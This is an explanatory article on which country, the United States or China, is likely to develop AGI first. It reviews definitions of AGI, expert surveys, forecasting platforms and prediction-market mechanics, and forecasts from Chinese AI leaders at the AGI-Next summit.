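# Which country will develop AGI first: what experts expect, and how national perceptions shape the AI race

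## What "first to AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. The companies nearest to building it are American and Chinese. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, American politicians and executives have described AGI development as a race between the two countries, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Few surveys have asked experts which country will win. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods of AGI forecasting for RAND, an American policy research institute, but puts the comparison of countries outside its scope. The question is difficult partly because "AGI", "first" and even "country" are vague terms here, and the answer depends on how they are defined.

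### The developers and the basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. In late 2026, most of them come from three American companies. OpenAI's newest is GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presented in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google sells Gemini 4 Neon, according to a price comparison reprinted in early December in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

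China has many more contenders, and none is as dominant. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Other contenders include Baidu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model in late November, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). Companies from other industries keep joining the race. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (The Information) likens three of them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch.

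Most of the Chinese companies release their best models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. The lag is the number of months by which one country's best model trails the other's on a stated measure. Compute is the computing power available to train and run models, and it depends mostly on advanced chips. The United States uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling these chips and the machines that make them, to limit China's compute. Developers can partly make up for limited compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to gain some of its ability at a lower price. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it.

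### Definitions of AGI

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this does not specify which work counts or how much of it makes "most". This matters for a contest between countries because much paid work is physical. If nursing, farming and building count, a country needs good robots as well as good language models, and a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the other.

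METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines AGI as AI that could automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from human psychology, defining AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human psychological tests to produce a total score, with 100% counting as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with very poor results on long-term memory. Under this definition, a laboratory that solved long-term memory could overtake one whose models already did more of the world's office work.

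GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how much judgments about AGI can differ. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. If he is right, the United States has won the race. But Astra does not seem to meet METR's definition. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, lists Astra's scores on tests of ordinary office work, including 59.3% on a set of realistic tasks and 41.4% on a test of multi-step workflows. These scores do not convert neatly into a share of jobs, but they seem too low for the "vast majority" that the definition requires.

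So by a loose definition, AGI already exists and America developed it first. A strict one puts AGI in the future, and the later it arrives, the more time the trailing country has to catch up or fall further behind. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with several levels of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises these levels, which run from the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, through the 90th and 99th, to better than all humans. Different countries could be the first to reach different levels.

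### Four senses of "first"

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. The public announcement may come at a different time from all three, so a country can be first in at least four ways: training the system, announcing it, deploying it widely, or gaining lasting power from it.

Training is the hardest of the four to observe, because the system would probably exist inside one company for some time before outsiders knew. A laboratory's best model may not be the best one on sale. OpenAI, for example, abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, allows that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable,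 in which case no one could date it.

An announcement is easy to observe but proves little. Brockman's announcement came only days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia also declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Astra meets one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition.

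The test results behind the excitement also need careful interpretation. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard setup, which removes that memory so that models from different companies can compete on equal terms. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that a claimant who also chooses the benchmark can pick tasks that produce the desired result. A Chinese company could make the same announcement using a test it chose.

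Ranking countries by how widely their AI is deployed can give a different order from ranking them by capability, as today's models show. On OpenRouter, a platform where developers switch between models from many companies, seven of the ten most-used models in the third week of November 2026 were Chinese. Those seven took 89% of the top ten's tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* ("Four ways Chinese AI companies are becoming independent of American GPUs"). But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who care a lot about price. Among ordinary users the order reverses. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while 80,000 Hours puts ChatGPT at more than twice that every week.

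Governments mostly care about lasting power, and the link from the other three senses to this one is weaker than race talk suggests. CNAS argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. The country would have to apply the system to particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might not always work. The standard precedent is electricity, which American factories adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AGI could be far shorter. Still, the claim that building AGI first means winning needs an argument, and many people skip that argument by including the strategic advantage in the definition of AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the most common formulation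 of AGI is a system that matches humans on most cognitive tasks and *thereby* gives crucial strategic advantages to whoever has it first.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to an AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures.

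### Why a company's model counts as a country's

Companies train these models, but governments get the credit or the blame, partly because the state where a company is headquartered can tax it, regulate it, become its first customer and forbid it to sell abroad. Leaders also like to claim the achievement. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and said that Americans had invented it, according to *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

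GPT-6 Astra is an easy case, since an American company trained it on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Others are messier:

- **Staff.** More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, though growing numbers now stay there to work. An American win would owe a good deal to Chinese universities.
- **Data centres abroad.** Chinese companies have rented compute in other Asian countries. After Washington tightened its rules on such rentals, Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases, Tom's Hardware notes. A model trained that way is Chinese by ownership, yet it depends on chips whose use the American government can restrict.
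- **Open weights.** Once a developer publishes a model, other people run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found eight providers offering Zhipu's GLM-5 on OpenRouter in September 2026, and over one 24-hour period outside providers handled 75% of its tokens there; the figures come from the Turkish site DonanımHaber, in *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* ("Chinese AIs top the usage charts but struggle to earn revenue"). If the first AGI had open weights, its country of origin would share it with every country that had enough chips to run it.
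- **Third countries.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent. An American company could also train a model in a Gulf state, where the host would control the site and the electricity, and Washington would control the supply of chips.

The convention is to assign an AI developer to the country where its parent company has its headquarters, which makes Google DeepMind American and Zhipu Chinese. This is sensible for counting models, but it is a much weaker guide to who could switch a system off, copy it or keep it from others, which is what matters for lasting power.

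### Three questions that people confuse

Who leads today is a matter of measurement. In late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, and most estimates put China's lag at somewhere between six and nine months. (The index had recently changed its method, and the new tests widened the gap a little.)

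Any claim about who will reach AGI first is a forecast, and today's lead settles it only if AGI is close. A country that stays six months ahead will get there first, whether that takes one year or twenty. But nobody knows whether the lead will last, and over twenty years a new method or a change in chip supply could easily erase it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, combined the current lead with a claim about the race when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The second claim assumes that AGI is near and that China is racing towards it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke doubt that China is, and argue that the race to AGI is between American companies. *China is running multiple AI races*, from Brookings, describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints on them and partly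 because of Beijing's priorities.

Which country will benefit most is a separate question. America is far ahead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in September 2026, against $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies. However, cheap open-weight models earn their makers little, and the savings go to users in any country. Many observers also think that China is better at using AI in its economy, but a *Foreign Affairs* article of November 2026, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, disputes this. It reports that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and that small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek's model found they had no information systems to supply it with data. The outcome of that dispute wouldn't change which country trains the best model.

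### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Expert surveys record what specialists believe, but the answers can depend heavily on wording. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date differed by 69 years between a question about machines outperforming humans at every task and one about the full automation of labour. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets react faster, but they forecast only the event defined in their resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Benchmarks and chip counts describe the present. Official texts show what a government wants others to think it intends, and budgets are often better evidence of its actual intentions. Opinion polls identify the perceived leader, the country that respondents say is ahead, but respondents can be wrong. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, and RAND researchers acknowledge that their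 model of the race does not capture the full complexity of real racing. Case histories can show that talk of a race accompanied a decision, but they seldom prove that the talk caused it.

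## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Researchers have very rarely asked experts which country will build AGI first. Large surveys cover when it will arrive and how dangerous it might be. The closest evidence comes from questions about where conscious machines will be made, how many actors will be able to build frontier models in 2035, and which country will lead the world in technology in 2036. The answers mostly favour the United States over China, but the margins range from fairly clear to almost zero, and most respondents are American or European.

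### What the large surveys ask

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about the pace of progress and the nature of advanced AI systems. Their headline results cover dates and risks and do not mention countries.

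The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In late 2025 the panel answered a related question about the total capacity of the world's very large data centres. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute did not ask how much of that capacity would be in America or China.

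The panel's announced topics for 2026 don't include which country will develop AGI first. One wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), returned to when AGI will arrive. In the next, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The wave after that, covered in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about health and living standards. The panel is due to run until 2028 and lists geopolitics among its themes, so it may still take up the question of which country will be first.

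The gap may exist partly because the question is hard to write. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) summarises a University of Pennsylvania workshop where participants criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with unclear timelines, metrics and theories of victory. They were clearer about the present, and thought America leads in frontier models, computing infrastructure and capital but lags in adoption and public trust. Individuals have sometimes made forecasts that surveys have not asked for. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, has put odds on a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders, but that is only one person's estimate.

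### Where digital minds would be produced

The most detailed numbers on America and China come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Fifty-seven of them estimated what proportion of digital minds each region would primarily produce ten years after the first one. They had to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created in 2040 or earlier.

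| Region | Median share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 43.4% |
| China | 30% | 30.5% |
| Europe, including the UK | 10% | 11.7% |
| Everywhere else | 10% | 14.9% |

Thirty-four respondents gave the United States a larger share than China, 15 gave China the larger share, and 8 gave them equal shares. The mean shares were 43.4% for the United States and 30.5% for China, so the United States had about 59% of the two-country total, or 57% using the medians.

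The 59% is an average of respondents' estimates of America's share of output, not the chance that America wins the race to AGI. The same average is compatible with different expectations. Someone who was certain that an American company would come first, and that Chinese companies would copy it within two years, could reasonably predict an even split of production a decade later. Someone else might expect one country to make nearly everything, with a 59% chance that it's America.

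Of those surveyed, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so most were picturing a world more than ten years after AGI's arrival.

The definition of "primarily produced" moves the survey question further from which country will develop AGI first. Caviola and Saad defined it as the place where a system first qualifies as a digital mind, regardless of where the rest of its supply chain is. If an American company's model first became conscious during a training run in a Gulf state, it would count under "everywhere else", although it would usually be called American. Some respondents did expect production to move to wherever energy or infrastructure was cheap, and a few mentioned oceans and space.

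Several of the reasons respondents gave for a high Chinese share have little to do with who is better at building AI. One was that China might face fewer ethical constraints on making conscious machines. Another was that China's 1.4 billion people would need many digital companions if each person had one. A respondent could accept both points and still think that an American laboratory will reach AGI years earlier. The argument for the United States was more relevant to AGI. It was that digital minds will probably appear in whichever country leads in AI, currently the United States. Respondents added that China might catch up if the supply of compute or the balance of geopolitical influence shifted, and that political disruption in the United States made forecasting harder.

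Respondents also estimated what kind of organisation would produce the digital minds. The median answer was 65% for companies, 15% for governments, and 5% each for universities and open-source developers. Some argued that early movers stay ahead, so production will happen wherever the top companies are. Others thought that many actors would quickly follow if the first system were easy to replicate. Some also suggested that a military might get there first and companies would take over later. The ease of replication is probably the most important issue, because it determines whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

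Of the 67 respondents, 27 were based in the United States, 15 in the United Kingdom and 8 elsewhere, while 17 did not disclose a location. Since 42 of the 50 known locations are American or British, Chinese experts can have had very little influence on the result. Respondents may rate nearby laboratories higher because they know them better. It is less safe to assume that national pride affects their ratings, at least for Americans. Americans in general are three times as likely to say that China is more advanced in AI as to say that the United States is, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

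The sample was small enough that if ten people had switched from the American side to the Chinese side, China would have led 25 to 24. Only 18 participants were specialists in AI research or policy, and 7 were professional forecasters. Most of the rest were philosophers, cognitive scientists and digital-minds researchers. They answered within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, which had surprised many Western observers and may have slightly raised China's share.

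### How many actors will be at the frontier

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, surveyed its members and a network of similar institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected frontier capability to remain concentrated in two or three actors in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors.

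These percentages come from a 100-point slider that ran from two to three actors capable of building frontier systems at one end to dozens at the other. Each answer counted towards the side of the midpoint it fell on, so the 46% includes people who leaned only slightly towards concentration. But most respondents held firm views on one side or the other, and only 10% chose a position between 40 and 60.

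Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the split reflects a technical disagreement. If performance keeps improving mainly through larger models, more data and more compute, frontier models will stay too expensive for most organisations. If new algorithms or chips make powerful models small and cheap, many organisations will be able to afford them. This seems plausible, but age also mattered. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, as did 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64, compared with 32% of the 95 aged 65 and over. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion comes from the oldest respondents, who were also the largest group.

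The implications of "concentrated" for countries are unclear because an actor can be a company or a state. Three American companies make most of today's frontier models, so a respondent who expected concentration in 2035 could have meant three companies in California or the American and Chinese governments. The answers of the 54% who expected diffusion are easier to interpret. They may have had a view about which country would reach AGI first, but they did not expect the leader to keep the capability to itself for long.

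Respondents also rated how certain events would change their estimates. More than 60% said that nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate capability, and 53% said that a conflict between the United States and China would do so. More than 65% thought that a major open-source release at the frontier would spread capability. Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so if they are right, China's main influence on the race might be to reduce the advantage of being first.

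The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also includes a much more relevant question about which description best fits the most likely frontier in 2035. The choices included American dominance with China significantly behind, Chinese dominance with America significantly behind, two kinds of US–China duopoly, and five or more actors at or near the frontier. Brandt and Segal's commentary does not discuss the answers. Even the answers would only show who respondents expected to be ahead in 2035, which could differ from who reached AGI first.

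Of the respondents who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. The respondents were informed, but mostly about international relations. Only 17% gave AI or computer science research as their main field, and 39% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI.

### Which country will lead in technology

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists and professional futurists every year. Its latest survey, conducted in November and December 2025, had 447 respondents from 72 countries. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% expected the United States to be the leading power in technological innovation in 2036 and 44% expected China. *Global Foresight 2036* adds that 5% chose the European Union.

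In the same survey, 58% expected AGI to exist by 2036, defined as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". Respondents were almost evenly divided about which country would then lead in technological innovation, with a margin of only three points, or about 13 of 447 people. This is suggestive, but technological innovation covers much more than AI. A respondent could expect an American AGI and Chinese leadership in batteries, robots and other technologies.

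Earlier editions were more confident in America:

| Survey date | Respondents | Share who were US citizens | Share expecting the US to lead in technology ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 288 | 60% | 63% |
| Late 2024 | 357 | just under 55% | 58% |
| Late 2025 | 447 | about half | 47% |

The first row combines the description of respondents in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034* with the comparison in *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025). The steady decline may partly reflect a loss of faith in the United States, but two other things also changed. One was the proportion of Americans among the respondents, which fell each year. This could explain only part of the decline, because a five-point fall in the American share can lower the percentage choosing the United States by at most five points, and only if every American chose it and nobody else did,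 whereas the last drop was 11 points.

The wording also seems to have changed. The two earlier surveys reported how many people expected the United States to be the "dominant" innovator, while the latest one reports which power people expected to be "leading". "Leading" is easier to achieve than "dominant", which should raise the US figure, but a direct choice between countries may have lowered it by drawing attention to China. It would therefore be wrong to present 63, 58 and 47 as one trend line.

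### National differences between researchers

Two older surveys often come up in discussions of this subject, though neither asked which country would be first. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the 2009 conference on AGI for *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). Participants judged how likely a harmful outcome would be if the first human-level AI came from each of three kinds of developer: an open-source project, the United States military or a profit-seeking company. China was not on the list, which is a fair indication of how people in the field thought about AGI at the time.

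The first AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had 352 respondents. Those from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected this in about 74. The survey assigned people to regions by where they had earned their first degree, so a researcher who had studied in Beijing and worked in California counted as Asian.

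The 44-year difference concerns when AI would reach this level anywhere in the world, so it doesn't show which country researchers expected to get there first. An Asian researcher who expected it in 30 years may well have expected Google to build it. The result also predates ChatGPT and nearly all of the present competition, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese and American researchers think now. It is still useful as a warning about sampling. If estimates could differ by decades depending on where people trained, a panel with very few members from Asia may be missing a whole range of opinion.

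### Who answers, and what the wording does

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of a typical panel, made up of 272 experts. Of those who gave a region, 43% were in North America, 36% in Europe and 8% in Asia. Nine worked for a frontier AI company. The experts are international, as the title says, but their answers could not show what Chinese specialists expect.

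The Atlantic Council's results allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of respondents affects a survey's outcome. Among respondents from the Global South, who made up 18% of the sample, 76% expected China to be the top economic power in 2036, compared with 54% of the others. The overall figure was 58%, and it would have been 65% if half the respondents had been from the Global South. That question was about economies, and answers about AI might not differ by the same amount. Still, a shift of seven points would be enough to reverse a result of 47 to 44.

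Another difficulty is that each group of experts knows only part of the subject. AI researchers know their own field, but which country develops AGI first also depends on chip exports, electricity, government policy and work inside a few secretive companies. Foreign policy experts know about some of these factors but usually know less about the models. Neither group has a tested record of forecasting which country will be first.

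Where experts' forecasts can be checked, they have often underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on a very hard set of programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of the problems. The institute notes that in an earlier study, domain experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress.

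Errors about how soon AGI will arrive affect forecasts of which country will develop it first, because the current leader is more likely to still be ahead if AGI is close. Suppose that the United States is 7.5 months ahead, and that the gap drifts at random by about six months either way in a typical year (a figure invented for illustration). The chance that America is still ahead is then about 81% after two years, 65% after ten and 61% after twenty. With a faster drift, the later figures would be closer to 50%. A survey that asks about 2036 could therefore produce a near tie even if its respondents agree that America is well ahead now.

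Expert predictions of when AGI will arrive are unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys of researchers a year apart. Framing the question differently can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. A researcher whose expected date moves that much should probably also change their odds on which country will develop AGI first.

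A question's wording can make it unclear whether the answer is a probability. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. Critics pointed out that an answer of "30%" is a prediction about colleagues' opinions. Someone could be almost certain that a scenario would not happen and still expect 30% of the panel to choose it. A survey on the AGI race could have the same problem if it asked which country experts would *regard* as the winner.

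### How a crowd forecast and a market price are formed

Forecasting platforms avoid a few of these problems because anyone can join, people can update their forecasts, and forecasts are scored. Metaculus combines forecasters' probabilities into a community prediction by taking a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Because it is a median, one extreme opinion hardly affects it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative similarly collects predictions from RAND's analysts and an outside community of forecasters. The consensus on such sites can change a lot as a deadline approaches. For example, RAND's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether Europe would commit to sending a certain type of rocket artillery to Ukraine by the end of 2025. With about two weeks left, the consensus on "yes" was 15%, down 25 points in under two months.

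In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. A "yes" contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is $0.60, a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely values the contract at $0.80 and will buy, which pushes the price up. The price settles where buyers and sellers balance, and people read it as the probability of the event.

On Manifold, which uses play money, an automated market maker is always available to trade, so a market can have a price with almost no traders. In a simple version of this method, the market maker holds a pool of "yes" and "no" contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of "yes" is the number of "no" contracts divided by the total number of contracts in the pool.

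Anyone can open a market on which country will reach AGI first, and if the market is thin, its price may reflect only the opinion of whoever traded last. If a pool starts with 100 "yes" and 100 "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is 50%. When a trader spends 50 units on "yes", the market maker converts the money into 50 new contracts of each kind, adds them to the pool, and gives the trader enough "yes" contracts to bring the number of "yes" contracts times the number of "no" contracts back to 10,000. The pool then holds 150 "no" contracts and about 67 "yes" contracts, and the price is 69%. In a pool that started with 10,000 of each, the same purchase would have moved the price to only about 50.2%.

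Markets are also weak at pricing distant events, because a contract ties up money until it pays. If AGI is ten years away and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract with an 80% chance of paying one unit is worth only about 0.49 today. (Play money removes the interest rate, but traders' balances are still tied up for a decade.) The discount applies to every country's contract, so the ratio between the American and Chinese prices is more informative than either price alone.

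Forecasting platforms work best on specific events in the near future. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) makes this point in describing an early project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The centre wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and for technological tension between the United States and China, then broke each into narrower questions because forecasters couldn't usefully put a probability on a whole scenario. RAND's site has similar questions, including one on whether Washington would introduce new export controls on AI chips. To apply the answers to the AGI race, someone must still judge how much each one should change our view of it.

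### Questions about Chinese models

The Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* has already resolved as "yes". The community had put the probability at 81%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 65% to 90%, but only 37 people took part.

The crowd was right, but its record on the question is less impressive than the 81% suggests. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of 2.0, on a scale where forecasting 50% throughout earns 0 and being certain and correct throughout earns 100. The score covers the whole life of the question, so either the crowd stayed near 50% for much of that time or the question resolved early and the remaining months added nothing to the score. One resolved question also can't show whether forecasters are good at this subject. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as a general weakness of AGI forecasting.

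The result is also compatible with an American lead, since a Chinese model can be among the most capable in the world while an American one is the best. That is roughly the position in late 2026. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* discusses a harder test, a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis, and treats it as unresolved. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the view that the performance gap between the two countries has effectively closed. That view is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index in late November.

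The choice of leaderboard could decide the outcome, because LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, while Artificial Analysis combines benchmark results. A Chinese model that people liked talking to could top LMArena while remaining well behind on Artificial Analysis.

Training compute offers a clearer test. A platform can ask whether an American or a foreign developer will be the first to train a model with more than a fixed number of operations. Epoch AI and others estimate training compute from outside, so the question can be resolved even if the developer discloses little. But compute is only an input. A laboratory with a more efficient method might reach AGI below the threshold, and a model trained above it might still have disappointing capabilities.

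A question that directly asked which country will develop AGI first would need resolution criteria that define "AGI", "first" and a country's model. It would also need a "nobody by this date" option. Without one, a low probability for China could mean that forecasters expect America to win, or just that they expect no AGI before the deadline. A forecaster who gives the United States 30%, China 15% and nobody 55% thinks America is twice as likely as China to be first by the deadline, but a journalist could accurately report that the forecaster gives America less than a one-in-three chance.

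## Predictions by AI leaders in China and the United States

Executives and researchers at the leading AI companies often talk about the contest between China and the United States, but they rarely forecast which country will reach AGI first. They usually say who is ahead now, or which country will have the best company in a few years. Most of those quoted here think the United States leads, typically by months. Chinese companies have shown that they can catch up quickly, but those quoted disagree more about whether they can take the lead. Company insiders know things that survey respondents don't, such as how much compute their own researchers get, but what they say may also be meant to sell products or persuade governments.

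### The AGI-Next summit in Beijing

Some of the frankest Chinese forecasts come from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates an abridged version of the proceedings into English. Li Guangmi, who moderated the closing panel, asked how likely it was that in three to five years "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team", and what would have to change first.

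Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question" and talked about obstacles until Li asked him for a number. He said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic". A second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), has the same figure. However, The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as "less than 20 percent" and describes the event as a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic. That is easier to achieve than the outcome in the transcript, because a company could overtake both and still trail Google.

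Both versions are about who will have the best company by Lin's window of January 2029 to January 2031, not who will develop AGI first. If an American laboratory built AGI in 2027 and Alibaba overtook it in 2030, the answer to Li's question would be yes even though America had been first. The 20% is more useful as an insider's view of whether the current ranking of companies will last a few more years.

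Lin's main reason was compute. He thought that America might have between 10 and 100 times as much as China, and that companies like OpenAI devoted a huge amount of theirs to next-generation research. His own side used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments. The gap in research compute is therefore wider than the gap in total compute. For example, if an American laboratory had ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and spent half of it on research, while the Chinese one could spare only a tenth, the American laboratory would have 50 times as much compute for research (both shares are hypothetical).

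Lin also argued the other side, saying that rich laboratories waste chips, while poor ones have to make their algorithms and infrastructure work well together and might one day design their models and chips together too. He had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team, which needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether models would still be transformers by then, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He wouldn't commit to an answer, and three years later models were still transformers. Lin thought scarcity might yet force this kind of innovation, but he didn't think the odds were high.

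Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought the probability was "actually quite high", although nobody pressed him for a number. His reason was that Chinese companies replicate new discoveries very quickly and often improve on them, as they have done with electric cars. He then named three obstacles:

- **Chip production.** China has plenty of electricity and infrastructure, but it lacks advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and a mature software ecosystem.
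- **The business market.** American companies are more willing to pay for AI, so many Chinese teams that build tools for businesses look for customers abroad.
- **Appetite for risk.** Chinese researchers are very good at improving a method that someone else has proved, but too few of them bet on an unproven one.

Yao considered the third obstacle the most important. He said that a Chinese team could work out a proven technique such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) within months, but that nobody knew how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning, or whether it was possible. GPT-5 did very badly on long-term memory in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the work that Yao thinks Chinese researchers avoid may be some of the work still needed for AGI.

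Earlier in the discussion, according to Geopolitechs, Li had asked which company in the world was most likely to lead a new paradigm if one emerged by 2027. Yao chose OpenAI. This is consistent with his optimism about China if Americans invent the next method and Chinese companies then copy and improve it. In that case, if AGI depends on a new method, an American company would probably build it first, and a Chinese company might have the better version a few years later. Yao did not draw this conclusion himself.

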